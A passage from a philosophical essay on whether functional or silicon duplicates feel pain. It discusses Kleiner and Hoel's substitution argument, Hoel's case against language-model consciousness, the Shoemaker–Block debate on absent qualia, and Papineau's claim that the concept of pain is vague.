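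- *pred* takes the internal data and gives the experiences that the theory allows.

An experiment on data *o* counts against the theory when *inf*(*o*) is not among the experiences in *pred*(*o*). A *substitution* replaces one system with another that gives the same reports, but for which the theory predicts entirely different experiences. Suppose both systems report pain, so the experimenter infers pain in both. If the theory allows only pain in one and only its absence in the other, the second prediction conflicts with the inference. In the tollbooth example, the barrier's movements correspond to the reports, the three-bit states to the internal data, and swapping the circuits to the substitution.

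Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can vary independently of reports, there is a substitution for every possible report. It follows that either all the inferences from reports are wrong or the theory is already false. They assume only that the theory doesn't make the same prediction about everything.

Substitutions refute a theory if its predictions are independent of reports. A theorist could avoid this by making her predictions depend on reports. A behaviourist, for example, says that being in pain just is behaving as if in pain, so on her theory no system could behave that way without being in pain. But Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the reports completely determine the data used for prediction, the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify.

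Someone who holds the biological view might respond by counting only reports from human beings. Kleiner and Hoel object that this would make animal behaviour worthless as evidence, even when a complex animal acts as if in pain and the theory predicts that it feels nothing. They add that experimenters could probably vary the internal data while keeping reports fixed within a single human brain, for example by magnetic stimulation. The objection about animals works against excluding all nonhuman reports, but it is less effective against someone who gives reports less weight the more a creature differs from us. She can still treat a pig's squeals as evidence of pain while doubting a feedforward network's reports.

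Kleiner and Hoel think other sciences avoid the dilemma because they can measure both sides of a theory separately. A physicist can measure how fast molecules move, predict the temperature, and check the prediction with a thermometer. No instrument detects pain the way a thermometer detects heat, and the same physical system produces both the brain scan and the report.

### Ganesh's proof

Doerig and colleagues say their argument doesn't affect functionalist theories such as global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it is available to many of the brain's systems at once. They sketch a feedforward network in which each layer copies the information to the next, so other processes can still use it at any time. They use "function" to mean something coarser than the functional organisation of a brain at the level of neurons. *When philosophical nuance matters*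 points out that the theories Doerig and colleagues attack also concern abstract structure that non-biological systems could share, and so may be compatible with functionalism.

Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, tries to prove that a broad class of functionalist theories is safe from Kleiner and Hoel's argument as well. He notes that changing a system's internal data doesn't always change what a theory predicts about it. He then defines a "Level-1" functionalist theory as one whose predictions depend only on functional states, which he identifies by their place in a set of transitions of the form

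(previous state, input) → (next state, output).

In the tollbooths, 110 in one circuit and 100 in the other both mean that the booth has received one quarter, so a Level-1 theory must treat them alike.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a Level-1 theory had a substitution. The substitute would give the same output as the original for every input, so, Ganesh says, each state of the original would have a counterpart in the substitute with the same place in the transitions. By his definition, counterparts are the same functional state, so the theory must make the same prediction about both. But a substitution has to change the prediction, so a Level-1 theory can't have one.

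This conclusion depends on the definition of functional structure. If two systems share a functional structure whenever their outputs match for all inputs, a substitution that preserves those outputs can't change anything that matters to the theory. Anna's lookup table would then share her functional structure too, just as we could find S1 and S2 in the rival Coke machine. Many functionalists would reject that consequence. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) warns against confusing computational functionalism, which requires looking at a system's internal workings, with behaviourism. Chalmers's principle isn't a Level-1 theory either, because it concerns organisation fine enough to distinguish the two tollbooths. The unfolding argument doesn't refute his principle, because unfolding a brain changes its fine-grained organisation.

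Ganesh argues that his definition doesn't make the theories untestable, because an output doesn't reveal the functional state behind it. For example, the tollbooth's barrier is down whether the booth has received two quarters or five. This is true, but it creates a difficulty for the proof. If the report is only that the barrier is down, replacing a booth that has received two quarters with one that has received five leaves the report unchanged. A Level-1 theory may predict different experiences for the two states, so there can be a substitution after all.

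Ganesh excludes such cases by requiring the substitute to match the original for every input. But if the report covers what the booth would do after every further series of coins, it determines how many quarters the booth has already received. The predictions then depend entirely on the report, which is the other side of the dilemma. Hoel later dismissed a similar functionalist reply as proposing a trivial theory. Ganesh has shown that a functionalist can avoid substitutions, but only by treating any difference that never affects behaviour as irrelevant to pain.

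### Substitutes for a language model

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) applies the dilemma to the networks behind chatbots. He compares a basic model whose connections stay fixed after training with two substitutes that give the same outputs. One is a feedforward network with a single layer between input and output, and the other is a lookup table.

Hoel argues that so little happens inside the table that a theory could count it as conscious only because of its inputs and outputs. He calls such a theory "trivial", meaning that its predictions can't differ from what experimenters infer. A non-trivial theory must therefore count the table as unconscious. If it counts the language model as conscious, it must rely on something that the substitutes lack, such as extra layers. Replacing the model with the table would then change the theory's prediction but not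 the outputs, which would falsify the theory. Hoel concludes that language models are not conscious.

That conclusion also requires the assumption, which Hoel states, that some non-trivial theory of consciousness is true. Without it, he has shown at most that no testable theory could count a language model as conscious, and an untestable theory might still be true. Thompson objects in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* that the argument also assumes that illusionism and interactionist dualism, the view that a nonphysical mind affects the body, are false. In Kleiner and Hoel's framework, a system's reports do come only from its physical configuration, which an interactionist would deny. An illusionist may be content with a theory of why people *claim* to have experiences, though Hoel thinks such a theory is probably trivial.

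Hoel argues that the same reasoning doesn't show that people are unconscious, because people never stop learning. After burning her hand on a pan, Anna reacts differently to the same pan, which a system that never changes can't do. A lookup table could respond correctly if it received her whole history along with each new event, but Hoel says this changes the input and so isn't a proper substitution. He makes the same point about a chatbot, which receives the entire conversation again before each reply.

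This doesn't rule out a table that keeps its own record of events, as the rival Coke machine did. Hoel allows that a substitute might learn by changing an internal memory. If the table's record counts as learning, a theory that requires only learning would leave open whether the table is conscious. If it doesn't, the theory makes different predictions about two systems with the same behaviour, and the original problem returns. Hoel admits that he hasn't ruled out every substitute for a system that learns.

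In June 2026 the blogger Julian questioned whether the lookup table could give any reports at all. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (Julian, 2026) calculates the size of a table for Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that fits into about 40 gigabytes. The model accepts up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,688, so a table of its responses would take up about 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. Julian argues that Hoel's inferences are supposed to be empirical, and nobody can observe the outputs of a table that nobody can build, so there is no inference about the table to hold fixed. Like Shieber, Julian concludes that anyone who sees such outputs can rule out a table.

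A reply below the post, evidently by Hoel, says that substitutes don't have to be buildable. If physicists could precisely describe a machine that would refute general relativity, they wouldn't keep the theory just because the machine was too large to build. The reply adds that the argument could use other substitutes, such as the shortest program that gives the same outputs.

The rejoinder is right that we can know what the table would output without building it, because we specify it to match the model. But Hoel had argued that language models differ from people because known methods could construct substitutes for the models, whereas substitutes for people might be impossible to define. If size doesn't matter, that contrast is weaker, and his case for treating people differently depends more on learning. The shortest program avoids the problem of size, since it can't be longer than the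 model's own program. But nobody knows how it would work, and it might have enough internal structure for a theory to count it as conscious.

### When a typewriter is a substitute

In Kleiner and Hoel's framework, whether one system can replace another depends on which reports the experiment collects. Suppose an experimenter asks Anna a single question and records only the words "I am in pain". The typewriter produces the same words, so it can serve as a substitute if typewriters are among the systems the experiment could test. The definition permits a different substitute for each possible report, so several typewriters that each produce one sentence could also replace her.

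Nobody would give up a theory of pain because it implied that these typewriters feel nothing. We wouldn't take the printed sentence as evidence of pain, since the machine prints it whatever happens. A defender of integrated information theory also wants to reject the unfolded brain's reports as evidence of pain, but can't give the same reason. The unfolded brain would pass the trials that the typewriter failed, at least for as long as its design allowed. On a dispositional theory of belief, it would judge that it was in pain.

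The unfolded brain is therefore a harder case for the functionalist than the typewriter. If she accepts its reports, she has to give up the idea that pain requires the brain's own fine-grained organisation. If she rejects them but accepts the silicon double's, because only the double keeps that organisation, Thompson can again accuse her of circularity, and she can no longer reply that the machine she excludes makes no judgement. The theorems show that we can't use reports to decide between theories that disagree about the unfolded brain. This is consistent with its being in agony or feeling nothing, so the theorems don't settle which option she should choose.

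An experimenter can still find out which kind of network she has. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network with feedback and a feedforward chain whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at the moment of testing. The feedback network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none. If she only sets the input and reads that output, she can't distinguish them however many trials she runs, but recording a single internal unit gives her odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. To conclude anything about pain from this, she would need a reason to think that the feedback matters, which the networks' reports can't provide.

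## A man working a machine table, and a computer that runs on fluid

An older form of the argument from judgement starts from how people know about their own pain. Ned Block and Jerry Fodor suggested in 1972 that a state might have all the causes and effects of pain even though the person in it felt nothing. Functionalism would have to count that person as being in pain, which Block and Fodor found unacceptable. In *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975), Shoemaker replied that if such a state were possible, nobody could know that their own pain felt like anything.

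### How Anna knows that her hand hurts

On Shoemaker's account, the pain in Anna's burnt hand has three kinds of effect. It changes what she does, makes her think something is wrong with her body, and tends to make her believe that she feels a certain way, one she dislikes. A state with exactly the same causal role would have to produce all three, including the belief about how she feels.

Suppose that such a state could lack felt character. A person in it would believe, wrongly, that she felt something bad. Shoemaker asks what entitles any of us to rule out being in this position. Anna can't appeal to her behaviour, because the person who feels nothing behaves the same way. Introspection doesn't help either, because it works by giving people beliefs about their own states, and the two of them have the same beliefs.

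A brain scan wouldn't settle whether a man who complains of pain really feels it. Suppose the scan shows that he lacks the neural activity other people have when they complain. This would count against his pain only if we already knew that the others felt something. But their only evidence that they do is behaviour and introspection, and he has equally good evidence of both kinds.

If a duplicate of pain could lack felt character, felt character would be irrelevant to everything people know about minds, including their own. Shoemaker thinks it would then be sensible to deny that pain needs any felt character. But he finds it absurd to suppose that people who describe how they feel are talking about something nobody could know. He concludes that it is logically impossible for a state to have the causal role of pain without having felt character.

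Unlike Chalmers's linking principle, Shoemaker's argument applies to Robot directly and needs no series of operations.

Shoemaker assumes that, on a causal theory of knowledge, nobody can know about a feature of a mental state if that feature makes no difference to what the state causes. This assumption is narrower than verificationism, the doctrine that a claim means nothing unless someone could check it, and he denies relying on that doctrine.

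Even if the argument works, it gives the functionalist less than she needs. Shoemaker allows that two people with the same organisation might see colours differently, so that tomatoes look to one of them the way grass looks to the other. He accepts that, if so, a belief about one *particular* felt character can't be defined in purely functional terms. His argument uses only the more general belief that one feels some way or other, which he thinks can be. So it shows at most that the silicon double's state has *some* felt character, which might not be that of Anna's burn. Shoemaker finds such differences harder to imagine for pain than for colour, but doesn't argue that they are impossible.

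### The man with the blackboard

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, set out Shoemaker's reasoning as two premises about causes, a premise about knowledge and a conclusion. In the terms used here, it runs:

- (A) If a state with the causal role of pain could lack felt character, then felt character makes no difference to what pain causes.
- (B) If a feature of a mental state makes no difference to what the state causes, nobody can know about that feature.
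- (C) People do know about the felt character of their pains.
- (D) So a state with the causal role of pain cannot lack felt character.

Block was willing to accept a causal theory of knowledge, and he agreed that people know how their pains feel. He thought the mistake was in (A).

To explain why, he imagined a body that looks like an ordinary person's, say Anna's, but has a hollow head. Signals from the sense organs light up a bank of lamps there, and buttons on a console activate the nerves that control the muscles. One wall holds an enormous machine table that describes Anna in the same way that four cells describe the Coke machine. A little man works inside with a blackboard.

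If Anna is in state 1,975, the man starts by writing that number on the board. The lamps show a pattern he has learnt to recognise as input 342. He finds the box where row 342 meets column 1,975, and reads that he should go to state 7,651 and produce a certain output. He rubs out the old number, writes the new one, presses the buttons for that output, and looks at the lamps again. He doesn't need to understand English or know what sort of thing he is controlling.

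When Anna has a headache and calls for aspirin, the body calls for aspirin too. The man pressing the buttons may feel fine, and Block asks why we should think the system he belongs to has a headache. If it doesn't, its state has the causal role of pain but no felt character. Block calls such a state "ersatz pain", a phrase he took from Larry Davis.

He doesn't offer the example as proof that ersatz pain is possible, because intuitions about such cases are easy to manipulate. Some philosophers have the opposite intuition, or at least accept the opposite conclusion. Block (1995), in *Qualia*, reports that many critics accept that a country's economy would have experiences if it shared a person's functional organisation.

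Block also says that the system with the little man "seems as lacking in thought as in qualia". If so, it doesn't judge that it has a headache. That makes it a counterexample to line 3 of the argument from judgement, which says that functional duplicates make the same judgements, but not to line 5, which moves from "same judgement" to "same pain". Of the three readings of "judge", the causal one supports attributing the judgement to the system, since the table guarantees a state with the causal role of the belief. But we have no more reason to credit the system with a conscious thought than with a headache. Only someone who accepts the causal reading and doubts that the system has a headache can use the example against line 5.

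A footnote in Block's paper describes a case that suits this purpose better. In this case, the man's table follows a detailed scientific theory of human psychology, whereas the original table needed only common sense. Block thinks we would then have a reason to credit the system with thoughts, because a psychological theory that is true of us would be true of it. We would have no similar reason to credit it with feelings if physiology turned out to be the science that explains them.

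A functionalist can object that neither system is a close enough duplicate of Anna because, like the lookup table, they have nothing inside that corresponds to her individual neurons. But Block's reply to Shoemaker mainly concerns what would follow for *Anna's* pain if some other system, of any kind, had ersatz pain, so it doesn't depend on the little man.

### Fluid, springs and the colour of wires

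Block thinks nothing would follow about whether Anna's own feelings have effects. One computer could work by pushing fluid through pipes, and another could perform the same computations electrically. The electrical machine shows that a computer can do this job without fluid, but the fluid still matters in the first machine, which would stop if someone drained it.

In the same way, the way Anna's pain feels might make her snatch her hand away and believe she is in pain, even if something else causes the same reaction and belief in another system. Premise (A) does not account for this possibility.

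According to Block, Shoemaker compared felt character to the colour of the wires in a computer that nobody can open. Red and green wires carry the same signals, so we couldn't learn their colour from anything the computer does. On a causal theory of knowledge, we could never know about such a feature. But someone who believes ersatz pain is possible can instead compare felt character to the fluid in a computer that runs on fluid.

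This answers the objection that, on the biological view, Anna's pain couldn't be what makes her complain. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) considers a version of the objection that infers the same causes from the same effects. It holds that our feelings help cause our behaviour, so if another creature behaves the same way for functionally identical reasons, feelings must help cause its behaviour too. Block replies that even if fluid helps cause one computer's behaviour, we can't infer that a functionally identical computer contains fluid. A critic of functionalism can therefore say that Anna complains because she hurts, while her double complains because of what its chips do.

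### Two ways to make no difference

Shoemaker's argument depends on the idea that felt character "makes no difference", and Block points out that this can mean two things. On the strong reading, Anna's own pain could lose its felt character and still have all the same effects. On the weak reading, *another* state could have the same causal role as her pain but lack felt character. For a mousetrap's spring, the strong claim is false, because an ordinary spring trap wouldn't work if someone removed its spring, but the weak claim is true, because somebody could build a trap that works without one.

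| | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|
| (A) If ersatz pain is possible, felt character makes no difference | Doesn't follow | Trivially true |
| (B) If a feature makes no difference, nobody can know about it | Plausible | Begs the question |

The argument works only if both premises are true on the same reading, and it needs the strong reading because that is the one on which (B) is plausible. If Anna's pain could lose its felt character with no change in her beliefs, then felt character plays no part in producing those beliefs, and it is hard to see how the beliefs could amount to knowledge of it. But (A) is false on the strong reading, for the same reason that the existence of springless traps doesn't mean spring traps would work without their springs.

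On the weak reading, (A) only restates the definition of ersatz pain. Premise (B) then means that Anna can't know about a feature of her own state if some other state, perhaps in a very different creature, could play the same role without having that feature. Someone who thinks ersatz pain is possible has no reason to accept this.

Block explains how a functionalist could miss the distinction. If pain just is a functional state, any state with the same causal role is also pain. A duplicate without felt character would then be a pain without felt character, so the two readings would be equivalent. But Shoemaker is defending functionalism, so he can't assume it in his premises.

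A small addition to the two computers shows why (B) is too strong on the weak reading. Suppose the hydraulic computer has a float that rises with the fluid and makes the machine print "I contain fluid". In the electrical computer, a voltage triggers the same message. The hydraulic computer's message is true and the fluid causes it, and the electrical computer's false message doesn't change that. Likewise, Anna's belief that her hand hurts could be true and partly caused by the felt character of her pain, which is all a simple causal theory of knowledge requires.

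### Can Anna tell which kind of pain she has?

Neither computer could tell from its own message which of the two it was. Shoemaker asked what entitles Anna to reject the suggestion that she is the one who feels nothing. It doesn't fully answer him to say that *if* she feels something, the feeling causes her belief.

Block also replied by appealing to physical differences. Yukihiro Nobuhara (信原), in *感覚質の欠如と逆転は可能か* ("Are absent and inverted qualia possible?"), explains that the causal role of pain includes only the effects that all pains share. Genuine and ersatz pain would involve different physical processes, so they could still produce different brain-wave recordings or head X-rays. If felt character is a physiological property, such a test could detect it.

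Shoemaker answered in *Absent Qualia Are Impossible* (1981) that if ersatz pain is possible, functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind. According to Nobuhara, he defended his position by arguing from the meaning of the word "pain" that pain's felt character could not be a physiological property.

Nobuhara notes that this argument is separate from the one about knowledge. It also brings the dispute back to the question of reference in Thompson's jacktlab essay. A functionalist who wants to use Shoemaker's later reply against Thompson needs non-introspective evidence about what the word means.

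Nobuhara suggests keeping the argument about knowledge and restricting it to introspection. People know that their pains feel like something without knowing anything about their brains, so this knowledge can't come from a brain scan. On the revised argument, ersatz pain would have no effect that let a person tell it from genuine pain by introspection. If she can't tell them apart, she can't know by introspection that her pain feels like something. Since people do know this, ersatz pain is impossible.

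Conee, in *The possibility of absent qualia*, denied that genuine and ersatz pain would be indistinguishable. As Nobuhara reports his view, someone who introspected an ersatz pain would look for a feeling and not find one. She would conclude that her pain was ersatz, although on reflection she would also believe that it was genuine. Nobuhara objects that the belief that her pain was ersatz would be part of her state's causal role. Genuine pain doesn't produce that belief, so her state wouldn't be a functional duplicate of pain. This seems right, since a person who believed that her pain was ersatz would presumably be disposed to say so.

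The weaker step is the one from "she can't tell them apart" to "she can't know". Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, points out that whether a person can tell which state she is in can depend on the state itself. A sober person can often know that she is sober, although when very drunk she can't tell whether she is drunk. So Anna may be able to know by reflection that she feels pain, even though a person with ersatz pain could never discover that she felt nothing.

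To explain how this could be, Macpherson proposes that when Anna judges that she is in a state with felt character, the felt character is literally part of her judgement. A creature that feels nothing can't make this judgement. It makes only a "pseudo-judgment", which it can't distinguish from a genuine one and which leads it to say the same words. Macpherson therefore thinks Shoemaker is right that no state without felt character could have *every* effect of pain, if one of those effects is a genuine judgement about felt character. But Macpherson thinks Shoemaker is wrong about another sort of duplicate, because a state without felt character could cause some intermediate state that makes a creature say "I'm in pain".

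Her theory, like Chalmers's similar view of judgement, would make the argument from judgement useless, because we couldn't credit the double with Anna's judgement until we knew that it felt something. Macpherson adds that it matters little whether we call the double's state a pseudo-judgement or a different kind of judgement. Even if we call it a judgement, it lacks the ingredient that would guarantee a feeling. A functionalist about belief, who will deny that any judgement has such an ingredient, needs another account of how Anna knows that her pain isn't ersatz, such as the view that a belief can be knowledge if it comes from a reliable process. Macpherson finds that answer unsatisfying for one's own mind, because it shows only that, if the process is reliable, Anna knows.

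Nobuhara also objects that Shoemaker accepts that felt character could differ between duplicates but not that it could be missing. Suppose a man has an itch whenever other people would have a pain, and the itch has the causal role of pain. He too believes "I am in pain." The revised argument would then imply that nobody could know by introspection that her pain felt like a pain and not like an itch. Shoemaker could reply that when this man says "pain", he means an itch, so his belief is true. But then a creature without feelings might mean by "felt character" whatever its own states have in common, and its belief would be true too. Nobuhara concludes that Shoemaker must accept both possibilities or reject both.

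On balance, Block's reply succeeds against the 1975 argument. Felt character can affect what Anna believes even if something else could produce the same belief in another system. Shoemaker's question about how she knows that her own pain is genuine is a good one, but it doesn't show that ersatz pain is impossible, just as asking how we know we're awake doesn't show that nobody dreams. Block hasn't shown that ersatz pain is possible, and didn't claim to. His 1995 article still leaves open whether a robot with a person's computational organisation would have any experiences.

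### Different routes to the same complaint

Line 5 of the argument from judgement needs more support than the judgement itself can give it. A functionalist who infers that the double is still in pain, because it still judges that it is, assumes that it doesn't matter how the double arrives at the judgement. With the typewriter, it obviously does matter. The silicon double is a far better substitute because it is functionally identical to Anna, but Block's two computers are also functionally identical to each other, and only one of them contains fluid.

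The comparison leaves open whether pain is more like the fluid or the computation. The electrical computer has no fluid, but it really does add numbers, and nobody would call the result "ersatz addition". A functionalist thinks pain is like addition, so a system with the right organisation isn't missing anything. Someone who holds the biological view thinks pain is like the fluid, or at least depends on something of that kind. Both expect Anna's double to complain about its hand.

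## A silicon double whose pain reports cannot settle the matter

If both sides expect the double to complain, its complaint can't show which of them is right. As a materialist, David Papineau thinks that pain is some material property and that scientists can rule out many of the candidates. But starting from this problem, he argues in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?* (2003) that more than one candidate will always remain, and that there is no fact about which of them is pain.

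### Two properties behind every report

Researchers who study pain rely on people's reports. They look for a property that people have whenever they report pain and lack whenever they deny it. Neural activity that occurs only with stabbing pains fails this test, because people with dull aches report pain without it. Activity that occurs with both pain and sensations of heat also fails, because people sometimes have it while saying that nothing hurts.

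Suppose a physical property P passes the test and involves the chemistry of human nerve tissue. A brain with P also has a certain causal organisation, which we can describe without mentioning the chemistry. Papineau calls this structural property S. Every human who has P has S, and humans have S only by having P, so both properties match the reports perfectly.

Researchers would normally test whether pain is P or S by looking for a creature that has one without the other. P guarantees S, so no creature can have P alone, but the silicon double has S alone. If it is in pain, then pain doesn't require P, and if it isn't, then S isn't enough for pain. But researchers find out who is in pain by asking, and the double's organisation makes it say "I am in pain" when someone pricks it with a pin, whether or not it is in pain. The report has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so hearing it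 leaves the odds between them unchanged.

Papineau says that taking the double's words at face value would "beg the question at issue". Researchers would have to know whether pain is P or S before they could know what the words mean. On his theory, a person thinks about her pain by "quoting" it, much as quotation marks around a word produce a name for that word. Anna uses the experience itself, or an imagined copy of it, to refer to that kind of experience. If pain is P, the double's thought quotes some other state, and its words "would have some other significance". This is a problem for line 3 of the argument from judgement as well as for line 5, because nobody can establish that the double makes Anna's judgement without already knowing which state its word "pain" names.

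### Why other people's reports count

The double's structure, rather than its artificial origin, disqualifies its report. Papineau imagines surgeons replacing a brain-damaged patient's pain mechanisms with a silicon prosthesis of the same structure. She is unequivocally human, but the structure ensures that she will say "yes" when someone pricks her and asks whether it hurts. Her answer is therefore no more help than the double's in deciding between P and S.

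Papineau trusts other people because he has evidence about their experiences that doesn't come from their reports. He argues that physical causes account for every physical effect, so if pain were something beyond the physical, it could have no effect on what anyone does. It is simpler to suppose that experiences depend on physical properties. People who share the relevant physical properties then share experiences, and normal humans do seem to share those properties. When Anna's neighbour burns his hand, he has both P and S, so he is in pain whether pain is P or S.

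Some discoveries would undermine this trust. Papineau imagines that men and women turn out to have somewhat different neural arrangements for pain, though both carry out the same computations and lead to the same reports. Women could still take one another's reports at face value, but not men's, because pain might depend on the neural arrangement.

### A vague concept

Papineau concludes that our concept of pain is vague and that there is no fact about the double's pain, rather than a fact nobody can discover. He says that not even God could tell whether the double is in pain. This vagueness is about which kind of property "pain" names, whereas Mogensen's was about how much silicon a brain can contain before its activity stops counting as brain activity.

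Papineau illustrates this with a story from Block. An Arctic people have a word for whale oil, and someone introduces a petroleum product that looks and works just like it. The old word applies to the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance with a certain chemistry or origin. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings before the product arrived, so past usage probably doesn't settle whether the word applies.

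Papineau agrees that a question can have an answer even if nobody can find it. He thinks the concept of pain is vague because of a theory about how such concepts refer. On this theory, they refer to whatever they track, and the concept of pain tracks human experiences. Since P and S sort human beings in exactly the same way, nothing about the concept ties it to one rather than the other.

Many people will object that the double either hurts or doesn't. Papineau replies that the double "definitely feels as it does", and that the vagueness lies in whether its state is similar enough to human pains for our word "pain" to apply. But he also thinks it is vague whether the double is conscious at all. He lists cats, slugs, plants and stones among the many "modes of being", and sees no reason to expect the phrase "like something to be" to divide them sharply. So "feels as it does" can't mean much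 more than that the double is in whatever state it is in. Anyone who is sure that a creature must either feel something or feel nothing will reject the thesis here.

### Pointing at pain and pointing at water

Thompson's jacktlab essay reaches the same conclusion as Papineau, but starts from one person rather than the reports of many. When that person points at her own pains, her pointing can't determine whether she is picking out the physical state or the functional one.

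A functionalist might answer that introspection does favour the functional state. When Anna is in pain, she knows that she is disposed to avoid the state she is in, but she has no idea whether her periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, is active. So she seems to be naming the functional state, since that is the one she knows about.

Thompson tests this reasoning on water. Suppose Anna points at a cup of water and calls the liquid in it "water". She can describe it as transparent, runny and cold to the touch, but she can't say whether it is a covalent or an ionic compound. Another liquid could in principle have all the properties she describes. If a word could refer only to what its user knows about, "water" would mean any liquid with those properties. Yet she may well be referring to H₂O, although she has never heard of it. In the same way, she can know her pain by what it makes her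 do and still be referring to a state of her brain.

The example shows that the functionalist's inference is invalid. It doesn't show that "pain" names a brain state, and Thompson doesn't claim that it does. The words "pain" and "water" may work differently. Many people would say that a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemistry wasn't water, but hardly anyone would say that a state that felt exactly like pain wasn't pain. This difference would help the functionalist only if she could show that the double's state feels like pain.

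One of Thompson's readers gives another reason to connect pain with its role. If the badness of an experience had nothing to do with motivation, it would be a massive coincidence that people mostly try to avoid what hurts them. This is a good objection to any theory that separates pain from motivation, but not to the view that pain is P, because P makes people pull their hands away.

Pointing alone probably can't give a word a meaning. In *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism*, Christopher Devlin Brown and Papineau imagine someone who holds up a shoe and says "that". She might mean this particular shoe, this type of shoe, shoes in general, or leather, so her audience needs some idea of what sort of thing she is pointing at. But people rarely make a word's meaning more precise than they need to. Scientists have never had to decide whether having a nucleus is part of the *concept* of an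 atom, because all atoms have nuclei and the word applies to the same things either way. Similarly, nobody who learned the word "pain" had to decide between P and S, since everyone who was hurt had both.

### If pain is material, which property is it?

José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2004 that Papineau's claim that pain is identical to a material property directly conflicts with his claim that no material property is definitely the one that "pain" names. If the first claim is true, it seems that some particular property must be the one.

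Christopher Mole, in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, answers on Papineau's behalf with an example about beer. A multinational buys Jones's Brewery and moves production to another site. It may be indeterminate whether the new product is Jones's beer, which means it was never settled whether "Jones's beer" had to be made by the old process. Drinkers before the takeover still spoke the truth when they called a pint "Jones's beer".

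Mole appeals to a theory called supervaluationism, on which a sentence is true if it comes out true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. Applied to "pain", the theory gives these results:

| Sentence | If "pain" means P | If "pain" means S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is in pain | True | True | True |
| "Pain" names a material property | True | True | True |
| "Pain" names P | True | False | Indeterminate |
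| The double is in pain | False | True | Indeterminate |
| The double is in pain or it is not | True | True | True |

The second and third rows answer Bermúdez, because it can be true that "pain" names some material property without being true of any particular property that "pain" names it. Given the last row, Papineau can agree that the double either is in pain or isn't, while denying that there is a fact about which. Mole replies to people who dislike this feature of the theory that supervaluationists already need it for heaps of sand, since they say that some grain makes the difference but no particular grain does. So Papineau's two claims are consistent, although showing this takes either a theory of this kind or a slightly weaker version of his first claim.

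Consistency doesn't make the vagueness thesis true, and *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006) concludes that Papineau's argument fails to establish it. Nicholas Shea's work suggests one way to resist the thesis. Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, explains it with an example from Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who also thinks that the concept of consciousness is indeterminate. Someone says of certain places where she lives, "it's that sort of neighbourhood". Those places have both little deprivation and few guns. She uses the phrase to predict, for instance, that someone will soon pick up the litter. If low deprivation explains why her predictions succeed and low gun ownership doesn't, then "that sort" refers to low deprivation.

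Birch doubts that this test could separate an organisation from the neurons that realise it. Anna predicts from her pain that she will remember the burn and avoid the pan. A psychologist can explain her success in terms of S, and a neuroscientist can explain it equally well in terms of P. To favour S, we would need successful predictions from pain in a creature that has S without P. The double will avoid the pan, but that counts as a successful prediction *from its pain* only if it is in pain. Counting it as one therefore assumes an answer to the question, just as taking the double's word does.

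### Block's android

Block thinks there may well be a fact of the matter. His example in *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* is Commander Data, an android from *Star Trek*. Data resembles Anna less than the silicon double does, because he shares only those causes and effects of human mental states that common sense recognises. Block calls the question of Data's consciousness "meta-inaccessible", meaning that we lack evidence that would justify a belief about it and can't conceive of what such evidence would be. He allows that this might change.

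Some discoveries could still weaken the support that Data's human-like behaviour gives to the view that he is conscious. One example would be finding that his counterpart of pain is the process that regulates the pituitary gland in humans, which nobody feels. Block stipulates that nothing like this is true of Data, and denies that being made of silicon is enough to justify the belief that Data feels nothing.

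Block also gives a reason to take Data's consciousness seriously. Data can say whether red is closer to purple than blue is to yellow, because something in him has the same structure as the space of human colour experiences. This is easy to overlook if we think of him as a machine that says "ouch". And if people concluded that he wasn't conscious because they couldn't find out whether he was, he could reply that he doesn't know how to find out whether they are conscious either.

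The philosopher Brian McLaughlin objects that physical make-up matters more than behaviour when we decide who is conscious. We think babies and paralysed people with advanced Alzheimer's disease have feelings, although they function very differently from us. McLaughlin concludes that Data isn't conscious. Block answers that Data also shares material properties with us, including his organisation, and that the example of the babies gives no reason to think those aren't the properties that matter.

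Papineau could accept most of this, since he also refuses to infer from ignorance that there is no fact. He and Block disagree about whether two creatures could feel alike in a way that a full list of their material similarities would not settle. Block is content with separate sciences of human and machine thought that share little but the word "thought". He rejects the same treatment of consciousness because he thinks a shared feeling would be a real similarity, not just a shared label. Papineau thinks this conviction comes from a habit of imagining pain as something over and above the material world. Because we think about pain by quoting it, any physical description seems to leave the pain out.

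This diagnosis explains why the question would seem to have an answer even if it had none, but doesn't prove that there is no answer. Papineau's view is still easier for a materialist to hold. A materialist who sides with Block has to say that some material similarity settles whether the double's state is like Anna's, and Block himself argues that realism about consciousness fits uncomfortably with a scientific view of it.

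### Does the argument prove too much?

The reader who defended "the same process" against Thompson's typewriter example also objected that Thompson's reasoning leaves open whether pain requires exactly these atoms. The reader argues that there would then be no fact about whether anyone else feels pain, and calls this "obviously nonsense".

The literal version of this objection is easy to answer. Anna's body has exchanged many of its atoms since she learned the word, so "exactly these atoms" doesn't fit all her own pains. But "a state of this particular brain" does, and Thompson can't dismiss that reading as far-fetched, because his own list of things he might be pointing at includes a single physical occurrence as well as a physical type.

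Papineau also replies that Anna's neighbour has both P and S, so he is in pain on either reading. That settles whether he is in pain only if P and S are the only candidates, and a third candidate, "a state of Anna's brain", would exclude him. The neighbour's reports of pain don't rule out this third candidate. Papineau trusts those reports because the neighbour and Anna are alike in the *relevant* physical respects, and which respects are relevant is part of what the objection puts in doubt.

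His theory of concepts gives a better answer. He says that the concept of pain tracks the experiences of human beings, not those of one person. Parents and children use the word about each other's scraped knees from the start, so other people's pains are among the examples that give it its meaning. A meaning that covered only Anna's brain would exclude nearly all of those examples. None of them involved a silicon double, so they don't settle whether the word applies to one. Thompson can use this answer only if he gives up the idea that each person fixes the meaning of "pain" by looking inward.

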